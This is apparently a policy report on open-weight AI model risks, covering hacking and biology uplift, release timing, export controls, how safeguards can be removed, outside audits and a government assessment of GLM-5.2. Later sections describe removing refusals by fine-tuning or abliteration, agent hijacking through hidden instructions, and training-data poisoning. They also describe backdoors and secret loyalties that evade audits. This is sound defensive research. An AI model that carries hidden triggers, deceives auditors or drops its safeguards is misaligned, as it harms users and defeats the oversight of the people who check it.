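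The harm from making an ability public a month earlier depends on the ability. If a hacking skill would let criminals do an extra $50 million of damage a month, the benefits of a good open model could easily outweigh the harm from one extra month. If public access to a biological ability created a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, one extra month would cause about 8,300 deaths on average. Nobody has good evidence for either number, but the comparison shows why a one-month lead could be acceptable for hacking and unacceptable for biology.

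By this reckoning, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam probably added little to the danger from hacking, since the best Chinese models were already better at command-line work. But if a state-backed model that could break into UK AISI's third network came out in January 2027, it could give the public that ability up to 11 months sooner.

### What the release date leaves out

Two models with the same ability can differ greatly in how useful they are to criminals. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a cluster of specialised chips, so many gangs that can't run it could use an equally capable model that ran on one office server. Ease of use already matters to criminals. A threat analyst told Axios that those who used to buy malicious chatbots and stolen accounts could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2.

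A cheaper model also allows more attacks. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If the failed attempts cost the same, a criminal would pay about $140 per network in the easiest of the three new tests. Halving that price would hardly matter to someone attacking one hospital but would save $7 million for someone breaking into 100,000 companies.

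A model that is harmless on release can also be a better starting point for a dangerous one. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so Zhipu achieved the model's large improvement in hacking through further training. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of the later stages of training. Few criminals could afford that much computing, but a hostile government could. A fully open release would help such a government more than the weights alone, because the developer would also publish its data and methods.

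Two models with the same general score may differ in their ability to write working exploits. Moonshot AI deliberately reduced this ability in K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. UK AISI didn't test it separately, so it is hard to say how well the reduction worked. If it did work, an American open model with the same general score and no such reduction would give attackers more help with writing exploits than K3.1 Pro does.

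A state-backed release can also change when a foreign developer releases its model. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It might have skipped the wait if an American rival had been about to publish. If Moonshot heard of an American release planned for month 4 and published in month 3 instead of month 5, the public would get the ability two months sooner, even though the American model would arrive second and appear to add nothing. A state-backed release could also delay foreign models if a strong free competitor made Chinese investors less willing to pay for the next one. There is little evidence for either effect.

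### When every funder makes the same calculation

The argument that someone else will publish anyway is flawed because everyone can use it. Suppose companies without public money would publish a model with a dangerous ability in month 8. The United States, China and a group of European governments each fund a model with that ability that will be ready in month 4. Each funder can truthfully say that its release makes no difference because the other two will publish that month anyway, but together they make the ability available four months earlier.

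The same thing can happen in small steps. One government funds a release in month 7 and calls the extra month acceptable. A second then aims for month 6, a third for month 5, and the first responds with a new model in month 4, with no government adding more than a month at a time.

Funders can correct for this by comparing their plans with a world in which no government pays for such models. In the example, each of the three funders would then count a third of the four months against its own programme. They could also agree not to fund the release of any model that reaches a set level of ability.

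The objection is a good argument for such an agreement, but a weaker one for one country refusing alone. *Red Lines* counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing capable open-weight models in June, and most would presumably continue whatever the US or the EU did. The objection also applies only to programmes big enough to affect the pace. Hedlin's tens of billions of dollars might shorten the lag, but Apertus, the small Swiss model, almost certainly doesn't.

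### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The same abilities can help defenders, who sometimes need a model they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. A defender with its own copy can also keep a list of unrepaired flaws off other companies' servers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu offered to use a GLM model to scan public software projects for bugs if their maintainers wanted it.

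Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their practices in a week, as ransomware gangs can. They can both be right, since a company like Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model the same day, while a rural clinic may be waiting for a supplier to update its scanner.

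A delay before open release can help if defenders get the same capabilities first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the Anthropic researchers consider similarly able to build complete attacks. This is good evidence that the delay gave defenders time to find flaws, but it doesn't show how many hospitals and companies had installed the fixes by the time GLM-5.3 was released.

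Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix days or weeks before users receive it, and anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for the Firefox browser. The model built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer, and succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each success took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed at about the same total cost.

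Attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. The researchers recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them. Both browsers already update every week, but that may be too slow against a model that needs two days to build an attack.

The value of delaying an open model's release therefore depends on how quickly users install fixes. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have the same flaw, and each month half of those still exposed install the fix. A one-month delay protects 500 hospitals, while the third month protects only 125 more, so a delay of a few months would provide most of the benefit for that flaw. But if hospitals start patching only when the open model appears, the delay just postpones the attacks.

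So far, it is unclear who has gained more. In early October, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because there was little sign of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He wrote this before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and said "fine" might be the wrong word. He still expects open models to speed up existing trouble without causing a sudden change in risk.

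Lambert campaigns for American open models, but the evidence is ambiguous enough that his reading could be right. A surge in disclosures may mean that the defence is working, because defenders disclose flaws so that people can fix them. Records of actual break-ins and of the models attackers used would be better evidence. Until more of those records are available, it looks worthwhile to delay publishing a model that is unusually good at hacking by a few months, as long as defenders can use it in the meantime. The case for never publishing such a model is weaker, though none of this reasoning applies to biology.

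### What export controls can reach

A government that wants to slow the spread of dangerous abilities has little hope of controlling weights that are already public, because even Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on an ordinary hard drive. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and that governments should instead choose how to release each model based on its risk.

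Chips are much easier to control. They are physical objects, each buyer needs its own, and few companies can make the best ones. On a Lawfare podcast, Janet Egan explained that American policy relies on this supply chain being too narrow for others to reproduce quickly. Limits on chip sales mainly slow the next model, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. They do little to prevent a $42 attack that uses a model someone has already downloaded.

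A hosting service is also easier to control than a model file, since it has an owner, an address and a list of customers. That is why the June order against Anthropic took effect within hours. But Lawfare notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders.

According to Lawfare, the US government was also weighing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. These measures would affect many users, because most organisations can't run a model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size themselves. Criminals could still rent it from a host in another country, while American security teams would lose a convenient tool.

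A narrower rule could require hosts to check the identity of large customers and watch for attacks, as OpenAI does with its own models. That would restore some of the monitoring that open release removes, but only for people who rent from a host. A single break-in attempt would also cost too little to stand out.

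## Whether safeguards can survive open release

Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own machines, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive.

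Safeguards on an open model would have to be very hard to remove, because only one person has to succeed. Someone who restores a dangerous ability can upload the altered model, and everyone else can then use it without repeating the work. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Refusals and outside filters

Developers of closed models usually run them with filters, separate programs that read requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish a filter with an open model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filter.

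Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, becomes part of the weights. But it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so someone can train the refusals away without teaching the model anything new.

Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, but it kept its general abilities. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights and were able to make every one comply with harmful requests without losing much general ability. Early checks on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results. Even ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes might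 make it less safe by accident.

Refusals are still worth having because they stop casual misuse by people who won't bother to alter a model. However, a government can't learn much from them about what a criminal could do. CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open models, but warned that users who host it themselves can get around its safeguards.

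### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A more promising idea is to keep the model from learning dangerous things in the first place. In data filtering, the developer removes the relevant material before training.

In the main early experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a keyword search to find training documents that might concern risky biology, and in one version a small AI classifier checked some of these before removal. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about risky biology, but about as well on other subjects.

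O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The protection lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 steps takes only about 10 hours on a leading chip and costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

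Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, also tested filtering on protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins and can help predict what a mutation will do. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models clearly worse at handling them but hardly affected performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only a rough guide to how much a model could help someone cause harm.

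Two other groups have tried to improve on document filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases. Their method can cut a passage on vaccines from an article about sweet potatoes and keep the rest. Their largest model handled medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing, compared with about one 30th for document filtering.

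*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In the largest model, undoing the combination took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone, but that retraining still needed only about one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training.

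| Study | Weights | Protection | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on risky biology removed | Withstood up to about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases removed | In the largest model, 13 times as much as after an attempt to delete the knowledge |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins removed | Undone for $47–79 in the largest model |
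| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Medical documents removed, plus reverse training | In the largest model, undone by 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone |

The token counts aren't comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers. The findings also differ on whether size helps. Recovery was harder in larger protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, filtering alone was about equally easy to undo at every size, and only the reverse training grew stronger with size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model in the table, so none of these results shows how filtering would work in a leading model.

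Partial filtering of training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. Anthropic researchers had more success using a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities.

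### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can filter training data only before they train a model. For finished models, researchers have developed unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. One common method scrambles the model's internal response to text on that subject and tries to preserve its response to everything else.

Unlearning has done badly in tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken some leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those methods had presumably only hidden the knowledge, since so little training on other subjects brought it back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026)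 warns that nobody can yet certify that an unlearned model has lost the knowledge.

Other researchers try to make the finished model hard to retrain. One method is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences meant to survive tampering, and none reliably did. One defence, TAR, slightly reduced the worst results, but the version its inventors had published scored only about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model.

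Inventors of such defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack these defences, they find a limit of several hundred. Funders should therefore give little weight to a figure that comes only from the inventor.

### Releasing a weaker or reduced model

A developer can also keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. This is harder to undo than refusal training because an attacker would have to improve the model's general ability, which usually takes far more computing power than removing refusal training does.

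In a 2025 OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. In biology, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly every internal test and matched or slightly beat the best open models. In hacking, training on 264 practice challenges barely helped, and the model failed in all five simulated networks unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model stayed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

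Those results are now mainly of historical interest, since the leading open models of late 2026 can complete attacks on simulated networks. They also depended on how much further training could improve a model at the time. Judging by Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a well-funded attacker might now achieve much more than OpenAI did.

A newer approach is to build a model with removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, text on each subject always changed that subject's module but changed the rest of the model only part of the time. Deleting a module then removed much of the model's knowledge of that subject. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, this worked about as well as filtering. It also took about as much training as a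 single model, whereas filtering would have required training five models to offer the same choice of abilities.

A developer could publish such a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted vaccine researchers through a closed service. But Roland and colleagues tested the protection against only about half a million tokens of retraining and expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the missing knowledge.

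### Removable knowledge and general skill

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that a model gets from particular documents. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement from an American developer of open models, suggests that much dangerous biology is of this kind because it depends on specific findings about materials, conditions and results that a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. The company calls this a hypothesis because a capable enough model might work out some of the missing findings.

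A user can also supply the missing knowledge while the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their filtered models each one with a research summary containing the answer. The models did well despite the filtering. A safeguard added after training made them worse at using the summaries, but no defence withstood a combination of summaries and fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when dangerous information is easy to find, because an attacker could read it without help. But a capable model could still explain a difficult paper or suggest why an experiment failed. Filtering should help most when the information it removes is hard to find elsewhere, so governments could help by restricting access to the most dangerous biological data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models needed data on a particular family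 of viruses to perform well on it, which suggests that such restrictions could work.

Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work because most of it is ordinary programming. A programmer trying to fix a crash caused by a long file name and an attacker trying to exploit it both start by reading the code, running it and testing a guess. A developer could filter tutorials on breaking into networks from the training data, but the model would still learn from millions of programs, manuals and bug reports, and few customers would want a model trained without them.

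The gpt-oss study supports this view. When the model failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as managing time poorly, using tools badly or abandoning a good approach too early. Developers work hard to fix these weaknesses because they also make models worse at ordinary office work, and each fix probably makes a model better at hacking.

Casper and colleagues list filtering out hacking ability as an open question, and Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't answer it. The module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers, not how well it could break into a computer.

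### What a funder could require today

Hedlin's purchase commitment leaves its safety criteria open. The evidence supports requiring some safeguards now, as long as the funder doesn't treat them as proof that a model is safe.

| Safeguard | Reasonable condition today? | How a tester would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, against casual misuse | Send harmful requests in the languages users speak |
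| Filtering of dangerous biology | Yes, for models trained from scratch | Search the training data, then measure the cost of restoring the knowledge |
| Unlearning and resistance to retraining | Only as an extra | Have outsiders attack it with a fixed budget |
| Reduced version | Yes, where testers find a danger confined to one field | Repeat every test on the exact weights planned for release |
| Removal of hacking ability | No reliable method yet | Measure what the model can do after modification |

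These conditions don't replace a release test on the modified model. If a filtered model regains a dangerous ability after $80 of retraining, the funder should treat it as having that ability.

Hossain and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point for testing refusals. For each kind of attack on their main set of models, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, a tester might report a model as dangerous when it was too damaged to help anyone. The tester should also have a realistic budget. A government that has promised hundreds of millions of dollars for a model can afford to spend a million attacking it, as OpenAI assumed a serious attacker might.

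Poorly written questions can distort test results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-choice biology test, where random guessing would score about 25%. Testers should remove questions that can be answered this way. They should also give the model relevant documents in one round of tests, because real users can do the same.

Thinking Machines already does part of this. Before it published its Inkling models, four outside organisations tested them, and the company itself fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. A public funder should have an outside tester do this fine-tuning too, since the developer has a reason to stop testing once the results are good.

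### Research worth buying and sharing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies how well open-model safeguards work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence. The most useful study to fund would be a large experiment on filtering training data. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their data included dangerous biology, then measure the cost of bringing the filtered model up to the other's level in that area.

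Training both models would be affordable, at about $8 million before salaries and failed runs. This is for models with 100 billion weights, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, at the chip price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Each would be more than 14 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Few companies have a reason to train a second model just to learn how well a safeguard works, so this is a good use of public money.

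Safeguards against hacking need a different experiment. Moonshot reduced exploit-writing in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a government could pay a testing institute to find out how much retraining that reduction withstands and how much it weakened the model's ordinary programming ability. Training-data filters also need work in languages other than English, since a model can learn the same biology from a paper in Chinese or Russian.

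Some of this research would be worth sharing with China, as Hedlin proposes. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Filtering might appeal to Chinese developers because it takes little computing power and doesn't seem to harm a model's other abilities.

Governments should share filtering software, test procedures and failed results, but not detailed lists of what to remove, which could also show an attacker what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, while Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the viral data they had removed and the code for restoring the lost abilities. Withholding such material is safer for work on real dangers, and a government could still let another country's testers see the results under agreed conditions. If Chinese developers ignored the filtering software,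 the funder would have lost little, since it needs the same software for its own models.

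## What an outsider can learn by inspecting an open model

Openness makes a model easier to check, but it makes the model safer only if someone does the checking and users act on the results. Supporters of open models often argue that they are safer because anyone can examine them. July's industry letter made a version of this argument when it warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The idea comes from open-source software, where a programmer can read the code and find the line that leaks passwords. But nobody can tell what a model does by reading its weights, so an inspector has to run experiments, which can miss a fault that someone has hidden on purpose.

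### What each degree of openness allows

| The inspector has | The inspector can | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | Send prompts and read replies | Whether the developer has changed the model since |
| Weights | Repeat tests on a fixed copy, alter the model and retest it, read its internal activity | What the model learned from |
| Weights and training data | Search for leaked exam answers and for dangerous or planted documents | Whether the developer really used that data |
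| Weights, data, code and saved checkpoints | Rerun parts of the training and compare the results | Why the developer made its choices |
| The company's records | Check decisions, internal use and incidents | Anything the company didn't record or show |

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, and the hosting arrangement limited the testers to a selection of hacking tests. With their own copy, they could have run any test they had the computing power for.

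*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the newest version of the Swiss model, gives an example of altering a model and retesting it. The developers used abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity behind a model's refusals and removes it. They then asked the altered versions how to make weapons at home. The recipes looked realistic but lacked enough detail to follow, and none went beyond what is already on the web. The developers left out biological and nuclear weapons because a home attacker would lack the equipment or materials, but a sceptic with the weights could test those too.

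Reading internal activity means recording the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it works. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this helps an auditor catch four open-weight models lying. They trained small detectors on examples of lies and honest answers, then measured how often a detector rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. Guessing would score 50%. A detector trained on 3,000 examples, using only the text and the probability of each word, scored 90%. With one layer of internal activity, detectors scored 92% after training on 100 examples and 98% after training on 3,000.

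The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average fell from 99% to 67%. Access to internal activity is therefore most useful to inspectors who already know what kind of lie to look for. It also matters less for some questions, such as whether a model treats two groups differently on average. When Goyal and colleagues measured this in small models, extra queries helped much more than seeing inside the model.

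An inspector can rerun part of a model's training if the developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Pythia models, an older open family, come with checkpoints and training code. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed training a Pythia model from its halfway point and added harmful documents to see how the model would change. Nobody outside Moonshot could run this experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

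### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what a government can learn about a model without the developer's help. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished testing on July 8. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Zhipu couldn't see the questions or change the model during testing. CAISI used a compressed version, apparently the same one Zhipu offers as a service, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Zhipu's published scores.

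To combine results from different tests, CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It assumed that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

GLM-5.2 looked stronger on some public tests than on CAISI's private one. It scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Zhipu had described its model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can't train on a private test's answers, which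 may explain part of the difference. The two tests also measure different skills, so the scores don't show that Zhipu trained on leaked answers.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than other open models did, but not as long as closed American models.

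The results on safeguards depended on how CAISI phrased its requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 known jailbreaks. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on 10 tasks that involved writing exploits, it never refused. This may explain why the nonprofit SaferAI, cited by The Next Web, found that the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks.

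CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' external filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had no such filters. A hospital running its own copy of GLM-5.2 would probably use it without filters too, but the difference means CAISI was comparing whole products and not just models. CAISI also didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although having the weights made this possible, so its safeguard results are a minimum for what a determined criminal could get from the model.

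The assessment has no results on censorship, even though the White House told CAISI in its 2025 plan to test Chinese models for it. The closest evidence is CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. GLM-5.2 comes from a different company and might behave quite differently. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove "information guidance", the party's practice of steering opinion by shaping content. A school system considering GLM-5.2 should therefore run its own test in the languages its pupils use, and repeat it after any fine-tuning.

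Two claims about how Zhipu made the model also remain unsettled. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Zhipu purportedly trained it entirely on Huawei chips. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment. An outsider can't tell from the weights which chips were used to train the model. Answers that resemble Opus's might suggest distillation, but a model can also pick up that style from the many web pages written with Opus.

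### Whether to trust a rival government's findings

A foreign ministry has good reason to be wary of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department cut off Anthropic's models in June and would have to promote American open models if H.R. 10152 passed. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the White House also told CAISI to work with leading American developers.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't read like an attempt to discredit a competitor. It called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and credited it with resisting hijacking. It rated the model's hacking skills about level with those of Opus 4.6, as UK AISI did on short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but found it less reliable and unable to complete any of the multi-stage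 attacks. However, Graphistry and another security company, Semgrep, rated it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The size of the gap seems to depend partly on the task.

Anyone with enough chips can check much of CAISI's work. A laboratory in Brazil could download the same weights, copy the settings CAISI published, and rerun most of the capability tests, which are public. It could also check that the model doesn't refuse to write exploits, because those tasks came from a public benchmark. But it couldn't repeat PortBench or the tests involving hijacking, malicious hacking requests, and sensitive biology questions, because CAISI keeps them private.

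Secret questions are harder to game, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that secrecy also makes it harder to verify an assessment's quality or compare it with others. A second government could write its own malicious requests and check whether GLM-5.2 ranks about the same against the same models. If the rankings were similar, that government could be more confident in CAISI's ranking without seeing its questions.

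Chinese researchers also test American models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both Chinese and American models. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are closed, so a laboratory repeating those tests would have to trust that OpenAI and Google hadn't changed the models.

Companies' tests of their rivals raise the same problem. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got around the safeguards of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, in 64–100% of simulated tests, but never those of protected Claude models. Outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 result on their own copy of the model, but the Claude result depends partly on filters that Anthropic can change at any time.

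### Behaviour that someone planted in training

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI didn't search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write unsafe code only when a programmer's files mention a certain ministry. No result suggests that GLM-5.2 has a backdoor, but ordinary tests would probably miss one.

Planting a backdoor may take very little text. Souly and colleagues, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Adding 250 of these documents gave models of every size the backdoor, though 100 weren't enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

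The result is alarming because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post 250 pages. An outsider might therefore plant a backdoor in an American or Chinese model without the developer knowing. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would plant a subtler one in a model as large as GLM-5.2. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

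Random testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of prompts, and a tester tries n random prompts, then

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random prompts misses it 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 30,000 prompts. If the model acts on the trigger only 70% of the time, a test of 10,000 prompts misses the behaviour about half the time.

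An attacker would probably choose a much rarer trigger. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases, so random prompts would almost never contain the right one. The tester also has to notice the behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it adds a small security flaw to a long program.

Some planted behaviours have no fixed trigger phrase to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models to secretly favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70% of conversations with users whose extreme views would help that politician, and almost never in others. They then tried five standard ways of questioning the models, with 30 replies for each. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best success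 rate was 17%. Knowing what kind of user triggered the behaviour didn't help without the politician's name.

### How well detection works

Just Security argues that whether a model has a backdoor can be measured and could be part of a standard for trustworthy models. This is reasonable for simple backdoors in small models. Microsoft's scanner, for example, samples a suspect model's output because the model may have memorised some of the text that planted its backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time.

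A model's own output can contain very few signs of a hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the subject. Comparing the model with a second one made that output stand out, so an inspector would know roughly where to look.

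Other methods need the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. But an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the inspector doesn't know the trigger. So far this has worked only in controlled experiments.

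None of this is enough to certify that GLM-5.2 is free of backdoors. It has about 750 billion weights, more than 50 times as many as the largest model on which Microsoft tested its scanner. The people who planted the backdoors were also mostly researchers who wanted to study detection, while a spy agency would first test its backdoor against every published scanner.

Subtler behaviours are harder to find even in smaller models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool. Tools that read internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools,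 and even the best prompting tools helped little on the models that were hardest to audit.

The weights were still useful because they let anyone run the model without the usual chat format, which many closed services don't allow. The best tool did this by giving the model many pieces of raw text to continue.

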